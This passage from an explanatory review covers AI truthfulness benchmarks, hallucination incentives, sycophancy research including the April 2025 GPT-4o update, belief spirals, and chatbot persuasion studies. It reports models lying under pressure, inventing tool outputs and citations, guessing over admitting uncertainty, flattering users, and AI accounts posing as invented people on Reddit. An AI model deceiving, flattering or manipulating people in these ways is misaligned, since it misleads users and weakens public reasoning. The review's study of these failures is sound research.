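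The argument for truthful AI is explicitly about society. An AI's false statements mislead people who believe them, and people who learn to distrust AI also reject the true things it tells them. Evans and colleagues expect truthful AI to produce a better-informed public, more trust between people and better decisions by voters. They also warn that personalized conversation could undermine a society's ability to correct errors, because a system could lie to the people who know least about a topic and tell experts the truth, so that nobody able to expose the lie would hear it. They doubt that the market would prevent this, because much of the benefit of truthful systems goes to people other than the buyer. These are predictions, and testing whether a chatbot's statements are true doesn't show whether voters make better decisions.

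### TruthfulQA and how it aged

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built *TruthfulQA*, a truthfulness test of 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a popular misconception. One question is what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. They tried their first questions on GPT-3, a leading language model at the time, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380 without testing them on the model first.

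The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person who had internet access and about two minutes per question. Larger models generally did worse. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Their main explanation is that these models learned to imitate web text, and larger models imitated it better, including its misconceptions.

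A model could get a perfect score for truthfulness by answering "No comment" every time, so Lin and colleagues also measured whether answers were informative. The best model gave answers that were both true and informative 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the human participant.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, report that the trend later reversed, with scores now rising with model size. They object that developers often present such scores as evidence of honesty, when the tests mostly measure knowledge. A high score shows that a model knows cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis, but it doesn't show that the model would still say so if it had a reason to lie.

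### Separating lies from mistakes

Ren and colleagues separate honesty from accuracy by asking a model about the same fact in different ways. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, for instance in a press statement. They then use several neutral questions to establish what the model believes. They count the statement made under pressure as a lie only if it contradicts a belief the model holds consistently, so a model can't get a better honesty score just by learning more facts.

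Across 1,500 examples, ten well-known models from early 2025 or before lied between 27% of the time (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2). In a larger group, models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). However, "lie" here means deceiving the user in some examples and writing something the user could use to deceive other people in others. A model that writes a false press release on request is obeying a dishonest person. The public may be no better off, but the remedy is to make the model refuse more often, rather than to stop it from deceiving its user.

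Newer models score much higher on tests of factual knowledge. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about Claude Mythos Preview, the model scored 70.2% on a test of short factual questions, up from about 46% for the company's previous best model. Its honesty score on questions with a false premise rose only from 76% to 80%. The largest change was on requests that needed abilities the model didn't have, where earlier models had often invented the output of a database or other tool. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 84.8% of these cases, compared with 26% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

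In June 2026, Anthropic also reported that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, were markedly less of a problem in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6. For Claude Mythos 5, it reported a low level of misbehavior, including deception. These are companies' tests of their own products, and outsiders can't always tell what the tests involved. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra didn't give the number of questions in its hallucination test.

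Other tests are less encouraging about honesty. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for government use in Dutch, gives GPT-5 the highest score for factuality (0.76) and the lowest for honesty (0.14). The older GPT-4o scored 0.43 for honesty. *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates AI agents working on real scientific requests, and 32.3% of its assessments record exaggerated claims, invented results or invented citations. Models have become more knowledgeable, but these tests measure honesty too differently to show a single trend.

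### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that ordinary tests encourage false statements. Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to make up at least 20% of birthdays at this stage.

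Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but developers also want it to do well on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for that answer, while the tenth gave partial credit at best.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40. One admits when it doesn't know, and the other always guesses. On average, the guesser gets 10 more questions right and 30 wrong:

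| Points lost for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 − 90 = −20 |

Without a penalty, the model that makes 30 false statements gets the higher score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t), which is above zero only if p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3. They want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because one more hallucination test would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing.

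OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released well after this argument was made, still seems to guess a lot. The news site Aigazine reported that it answered about 50% of the questions correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards models for admitting uncertainty, and had a hallucination rate of about 89%. That rate is presumably a share of the questions it didn't get right. If so, GPT-5.4 gave wrong answers to about 44% of all the questions and declined to answer only about 6%.

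Scoring is probably not the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that the people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. The claims seem compatible, because Xu and colleagues count any output other than the correct answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know".

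### Why safety researchers took up truthfulness

Truthfulness has probably been technical safety research's main way into questions about society's knowledge. The Singapore Consensus, for example, brings up epistemics by name in its section on truthfulness. Three features help to explain this. Researchers can score truthfulness one answer at a time, they can use the work to study deception by models, and they don't need data about users. Other subjects share some of these features:

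| Subject | Can researchers score single answers? | Does it bear on deception by models? | Can they do without data on users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness and honesty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sycophancy | Mostly | Partly | For simple tests |
| Forecasting | Yes, once the outcome is known | No | Yes |
| Variety of answers | No | No | Yes |
| Persuasion | No, they need people's reactions | Partly | No |

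Of the three features, deception seems to matter most. Evans and colleagues argue that people could more easily prevent harm from an AI system with the wrong goals if it answered their questions truthfully. This gives safety researchers a reason to work on truthfulness even if they have no interest in public debate. Forecasting has the other two features, and the 2021 safety agenda included it, but as a tool for leaders.

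Sycophancy comes close to truthfulness on all three features, so they can't fully explain why truthfulness came first. Timing may be part of the reason, since Evans and colleagues made their argument about society in 2021, before flattery by chatbots had attracted much attention as a societal risk. Honesty can also take a lot of work to test because, as *K-Bench* points out, a judge needs to know both what a system claimed and what it did.

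### When every sentence is true

Evans and colleagues would like AI systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they left this out of their standard because it is too vague to enforce. Ren and colleagues also deliberately left out lies of omission.

Suppose a town is voting on a bypass. A chatbot tells residents, correctly, that the road would shorten journeys and make the center quieter, but it doesn't mention that the road would cross the town's water supply. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind. A truthful system would have to say that it might. This helps residents who already suspect something is missing, but the others will vote without asking.

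False balance is another way to mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose 97 in 100 scientists agree, and a chatbot gives one paragraph to their view and one to the dissenters' view without mentioning the numbers. Ren and colleagues treat phrases like "some people say" as taking no position, so an answer like this wouldn't count as a lie. A truthfulness standard could even encourage false balance, because it penalizes overconfidence but not claims with caveats. Evans and colleagues consider requiring systems to state the consensus whenever they contradict it, but that rule wouldn't apply here because the chatbot hasn't contradicted the consensus.

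A better test could catch both problems. Experts could list the points an answer should cover and how much weight each deserves, and judges could score the whole answer. But people would disagree about those weights far more than about a simple fact, such as when a train leaves.

Hila worries about correct answers replacing learning, a harm that no test of answers could detect. Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to meet collective as well as individual standards for knowledge, partly because people could lose skills this way.

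Measures of truthfulness also don't detect when a single viewpoint reaches everyone, since each conversation can be accurate by itself. Evans and colleagues say that truthful systems should be allowed, and even encouraged, to propose alternative theories, but a system that never proposed one would still meet their standard.

### Who decides what is true

Any test of truthfulness needs someone to decide what is true. Lin and colleagues wrote all the questions and reference answers for TruthfulQA, and an outside reviewer disagreed with them on 7% of a sample, though they suspect the reviewer was wrong in some of these cases. These disagreements have few consequences, but an institution that could punish companies for what their chatbots say would have real power. Evans and colleagues themselves raise the comparison with the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

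A government might appoint sympathetic judges to assess whether AI systems are truthful, and later judges might rely on their decisions or on AI systems they had approved, so the bias would last. Even well-meaning judges could hold back new knowledge. In mid-2020, for instance, a health agency might have hesitated to let a chatbot tell people that COVID-19 was airborne.

Evans and colleagues propose several safeguards. AI systems could express almost any opinion if they added suitable caveats. Judges would rely on evidence rather than precedent and reopen old decisions. Several institutions could share the work, or a decentralized one like Wikipedia could do it, though having more institutions raises the chance that some group captures at least one. They point out that the rules would restrict only AI systems, so people could still say what they liked.

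That last reply is weaker than it was in 2021. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of published US news articles were at least partly written by AI, so rules for AI systems would now affect newspapers too. But AI companies already influence, through training, what their chatbots present as true. Without a public standard, that power stays with the companies, so the case for a standard depends largely on whether the public could hold the judges to account more easily than it can the companies.

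Judges could also stay out of controversies. Evans and colleagues think truthful AI would still be valuable for science and medicine if judges did this, but they acknowledge that AI might have to deal with controversial claims to counter propaganda or help voters. A standard that leaves out such claims would therefore do the least for public debate, even though it is the hardest to abuse.

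## How sycophancy came to be treated as a societal risk

In 2023, researchers studied sycophancy mainly as a cause of wrong answers. By March 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, had called it a "societal risk". This newer concern goes beyond truthfulness, because a chatbot can flatter people without saying anything false.

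Factual sycophancy means changing a correct answer to suit the user. Social sycophancy, a term from Cheng and colleagues, means endorsing the user's actions, views or self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting the user, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you".

### How raters' preferences become flattery

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots, all now obsolete, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one example, GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer of 2020. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", it apologized and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%.

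Sycophancy starts with the people who compare answers for the developer. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and checked which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

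The reward model then learns the raters' preferences. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and used the reward model for Claude 2 to score answers that agreed with them and answers that corrected them. A convincing answer that agreed scored higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the convincing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time.

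Finally, training can turn a slight bias into a strong one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes an idealized version of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward, and β is how hard the developer pushes for reward. Suppose a model agrees with some false claim 20% of the time before training, and agreeing answers all score one point more than corrections. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if β is 1 and 65% of the time if β is 2. If corrections scored one point more instead, the same training would reduce agreement to 8% and 3%, respectively.

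Shapira and colleagues used several public reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimizing answers against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others.

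Raters aren't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of small open models from different stages of training. Even the versions that had only learned to continue text deferred to a claim in the question, and they deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable person. These versions mostly didn't back down when the user objected, but every later version did. When the user named another answer, most of the later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as uncertain ones, so they seemed to be complying rather than weighing evidence.

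Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model agrees with a false claim. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement, which is one point in the example above. The model would still agree 20% of the time, as it did originally. The developer would also need software that reliably detects agreement, which is hard when a model agrees through selective framing. One detector may not be enough. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three modes of sycophancy that were completely distinct in a model's internal activity, but a program that read only the text identified the right mode 57.8% of the time.

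### The GPT-4o update

Sycophancy became a public issue after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

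ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions, which hired raters often don't. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on ratings from the person who asked makes models more sycophantic, because someone with a misconception is likely to prefer an answer that shares it. They haven't tested this, and OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from that of the other changes.

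OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Results generally looked good, but no test for release measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | These dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | People seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testers | Some felt the behavior was slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |

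OpenAI released the update because trial users liked it, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday, April 27, it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics are good. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had attributed the sycophancy to giving short-term feedback too much weight. It had also promised to let users choose among personalities, since no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. That choice could bring flattery back for the people who most want it.

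OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, which would make the harm "bigger than expected" in Critch and Russell's taxonomy. But its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so negligence may be a better description.

### What flattery does to people's judgment

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a conflict, choosing only posts where the community had said yes. The models took the user's side 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

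These rates include only answers that took a clear side. The typical model did so for only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements about harmful actions, though the study's 2025 preprint reports the same pattern when it includes the other answers. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. But the human advice came from Reddit and professional columnists, and friends might have been more supportive.

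Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either took their side or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a flattering or critical chatbot. The table shows how the flattering version changed people's answers on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical one:

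| | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery. Yet people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted them more.

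The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues explain that they left one out because readers often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which could make people feel guiltier than they should. The study also deliberately used ambiguous conflicts from participants' own lives, and nobody had established who was in the wrong, so some of the people who came away feeling justified may have been right.

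Endorsement isn't always harmful, as Cheng and colleagues accept. Someone who blames themselves for a friend's illness may benefit from a chatbot that takes their side. But a chatbot can be kind without approving of whatever the user did. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from agreement by rewriting the replies in a friendlier, more personal tone. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

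It's harder to say when agreement itself becomes excessive. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy, and object that the research doesn't examine how people perceive it.

Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "honest", so many of them apparently thought they were getting an independent opinion. This weakens another defense of flattering models, that users prefer them and can decide for themselves what they want. The user's choice of chatbot also affects people who had no say in it, such as the person who never gets an apology.

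Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before a model is released. The GPT-4o episode only partly supports this conclusion. User feedback probably made the model more flattering, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though its trial users had liked it.

### Belief spirals

In long conversations, a chatbot's agreement can compound. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

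By late 2025, a group called the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with chatbots left people convinced of outlandish ideas. Reports had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies. But *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) notes that many of the people involved already had mental health conditions. A collection of cases can't show how often a chatbot starts a delusion rather than reinforcing one that was already developing.

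Chandra and colleagues used a simulation to test whether flattery alone could cause a spiral. Their simulated user reasons perfectly and starts out undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, the user states one of the claims as an opinion, and states a claim more often the more likely it seems. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and reports one. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic chatbot picks or invents evidence for whatever the user just said.

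The user assumes the chatbot is impartial, so they multiply the odds of a claim by 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, for each piece of evidence that supports it. If they hear 12 more pieces of evidence for the false claim than for the true one, they become more than 99% sure of the false claim. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot. It happens in about half of conversations with a chatbot that always flatters, because the opinion the user happens to state first tends to decide the outcome.

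Preventing the chatbot from inventing evidence made spirals less common but didn't end them. Each piece of evidence has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim, so at least one of the two pieces supports the false claim 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. When the user states the false claim, a sycophantic chatbot can then present real evidence for it. The user therefore hears mostly evidence for the false claim, although most of the evidence supports the true one.

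Warning users also helped but did not solve the problem. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them soon recognized constant flattery and stopped trusting it. But when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. For warned users, a chatbot that flattered them with selected facts was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selected facts are harder to recognize as flattery.

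Chandra and colleagues argue that if a perfect reasoner can spiral into false beliefs, we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people do. However, their simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot, and a less rational person who also has friends, newspapers and a doctor might do better. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) found that simulated users and GPT-4o-mini made each other more paranoid over 300 simulations. Neither study shows how real people would react.

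OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, according to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. The company also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics cites a figure of 800 million weekly users, which would put the first group at about 560,000 people and the other two at about 1.2 million each.

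The estimates show how many users may be in distress, but not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Some would have been ill anyway, and some may have turned to a chatbot because they were ill. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. This figure measures ChatGPT's answers and doesn't show whether users' health improved.

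### Mental health or collective epistemics?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats sycophancy as a matter of mental health and consumer protection. The research it recommends therefore includes releasing systems gradually, with real-world trials of their effects on mental health, as in medicine, and monitoring to find vulnerable users. Such trials would measure harm to individual users, whereas Yang and colleagues include sycophancy among the risks to a whole society's reasoning.

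Sycophancy may already qualify as a societal-scale harm because so many people use chatbots. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pointed out that even 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. To be a collective epistemic risk, sycophancy would also have to make groups worse at forming accurate beliefs or correcting errors, and harm to individuals doesn't necessarily have that effect.

Suppose the residents of the town voting on a bypass each ask a chatbot about it, and it agrees with whatever each of them already thinks. The vote will come out as it would have without the chatbot, so in this respect flattery is less dangerous than an error that a chatbot passes on to everyone. Flattery would do harm when the residents tried to persuade one another. If everyone arrives at the town meeting more certain of being right, the one resident who knows that the road would cross the water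 supply may convince fewer people.

To show that this happens, researchers would need to study groups. They could have people who disagree about a factual question consult either a flattering chatbot or a neutral one, then discuss the question together. The researchers could then compare how often the groups reach the right answer.

Existing studies supply only parts of this evidence. Cheng and colleagues show that flattery can make people more certain and less willing to admit fault, and that flattering replies are less likely to mention the other person's point of view. But their experiments were about personal conflicts and didn't include a conversation with the other person. In Chandra and colleagues' simulation, users in the same world ended up at opposite extremes, but they never talked to one another. Real groups might resist the effect better than these studies suggest, because neighbors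 at a town meeting will object to claims that a flattering chatbot would accept.

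## Persuasion at scale

Chatbots can flatter people without anyone planning it, but a campaign, company or government can also instruct a chatbot to change people's minds. In text conversations, chatbots are now more persuasive than champion debaters. It is much less clear how much influence this gives them over public life, where people first have to start the conversation.

### Evidence, selective claims and manipulation

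Suppose a city is voting on a tram line, and supporters set up a chatbot to win votes for it. The chatbot could persuade residents with evidence, giving them accurate passenger and cost figures, including those that count against the tram. It could use false or selective claims, either by inventing passenger numbers or by giving the true ones and leaving out the cost. Or it could manipulate residents, perhaps by working out who is lonely and hinting to them that their neighbors will shun anyone who votes no. People who hear false or selective claims are still reasoning about the tram, though from bad information, while the hint about the neighbors exploits loneliness, which has nothing to do with the tram.

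Some cases are harder to classify. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. They passed each person's answers to GPT-4 Turbo and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" the person that the theory was wrong. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered two months later, while people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model hardly changed their minds.

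In 2026, *Science* published *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, in which Phelan wrote that the study's researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues posted corrected data that September, which cover 2,044 believers in the main analyses and still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students also reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, so the finding looks solid.

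This seems to be persuasion by evidence, as long as the model would have conceded a point on which the believer was right. An instruction to persuade as effectively as possible doesn't guarantee that. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, could argue back, and got answers to the reasons they had given. The effect doesn't seem to come from the model's status as a machine, since *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that it also occurs when people think they are talking to a human. One could still call this manipulation, because the model's conclusion was fixed before the conversation began, it chose facts for their effect, and few people could match its knowledge.

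People may not be able to tell whether a chatbot is correcting their false beliefs or deceiving them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) cites research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to reject them. In the paper's own experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Whether a chatbot corrects false beliefs or deceives people therefore depends mostly on those who build and instruct it.

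A chatbot can also weaken a belief without supplying counterevidence. *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks* describes one that asked believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory. They held it less firmly afterward. This method relies less on the chatbot getting its facts right, though someone could use it to make people doubt true claims.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

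The largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 British adults discuss a political issue with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, relative to the opinions of people who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations with two versions of GPT were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

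The most persuasive strategy was to provide facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added only about 0.4 points.

Special training helped more. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would change someone's opinion most, then had a chatbot generate at least 12 replies at each turn and send the highest-scoring one. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on the biggest companies' models therefore wouldn't stop a group willing to train its own.

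More persuasive chatbots also tended to be less accurate. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

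The falsehoods don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. The false claims more likely appear because a model trying to produce 25 claims in one conversation runs out of good ones. If so, requiring persuasive chatbots to be accurate would improve what people hear without making the chatbots much less persuasive. The rule also wouldn't stop a chatbot from choosing only the facts that suit its side.

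Chatbots change people's views on candidates less than their views on policies, at least in the United States. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, the chatbots moved preferences between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by about 3 points out of 100. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effect was about 10 points. Most Americans had probably already made up their minds about Trump. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

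The effect also shrank when Lin and colleagues told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, falling by more than half in Canada and by about 78% in Poland. Most claims were accurate, but chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. One campaign could therefore mislead voters more than its opponent does, even if both give their chatbots the same instruction to stick to the facts.

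### Chatbots against experts

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 2026. These included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 persuaders in the first two studies had a higher estimated effect than AI.

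The debaters still lost after practicing against the AI that had beaten them. But the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12. AI seems to win mainly by saying more, so its advantage could be smaller in spoken conversation.

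AI can also affect what people do. In the same research, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behavior. But changes in attitude and behavior don't always go together, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act politically.

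The effects last for very different lengths of time:

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, 2024 | Conversation on an unrelated topic | Belief in a conspiracy theory down by about 20% | About the same after two months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points on political issues | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month |
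| Lin and colleagues, 2025 (US) | Chatbots for opposing candidates | About 3 points | About a third left after 41 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Conversation on a non-political topic | 12.9 points on political issues | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Human persuaders' effects, too, were no longer detectable after five to ten months. The effect of AI on donations had also disappeared when people faced a new choice about four and a half months later. Conspiracy beliefs may have stayed weaker because few people hear new arguments for their theory, whereas they hear new political arguments every day. But the studies used different follow-up periods, so comparing them can't settle this.

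### From a paid conversation to public debate

Participants in these experiments were paid, and the 2026 conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign has to get that much attention from people who may have no interest in politics. Suppose it texts a million voters and 3% of them have a full conversation with its chatbot, which moves their opinions by 10 points. The average shift across all million is then 0.3 points, or 0.12 points a month later if 40% of the effect remains. The opposing campaign may also be texting the same people.

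CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that US campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages before the November midterm elections, mostly to hear from more voters but sometimes to persuade them.

Getting attention is much less of an obstacle for chatbots that people already use. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote has started the conversation, and no rival is there to reply. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates. These chatbots don't normally have instructions to persuade people, so they probably change opinions less than the chatbots in the experiments did. But a company that decided to favor one side would reach far more people than any campaign could.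 Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if every campaign has equally good AI, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for.

Some evidence comes from outside paid surveys, though it has ethical and scientific problems. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users award points to commenters who change their views. Some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, such as a trauma counselor. A draft of the study reported that the AI comments earned points several times as often as human ones, but the researchers decided not to publish after an outcry. Many of the human comments were low-effort, and because people go to this forum to have their views challenged, the result is weak evidence about less willing audiences.

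The invented counselor persuaded people partly by describing a made-up experience. Many such personas could work together. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of AI-controlled personas that keep a consistent identity, remember earlier exchanges, vary their wording and adjust to people's reactions. The paper's main concern is a false impression of consensus. If one operator runs 50 personas that all oppose the tram in a local forum, readers may mistake them for 50 people with independent opinions.

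Coordinated personas are particularly relevant to collective epistemics because they can mislead people about how many others hold a view. Every post could be accurate and polite, so checking posts one at a time would miss the deception. Schroeder and colleagues are forecasting from what the technology can do, however, and haven't measured how much these personas change opinion.

### Were fears about elections overblown?

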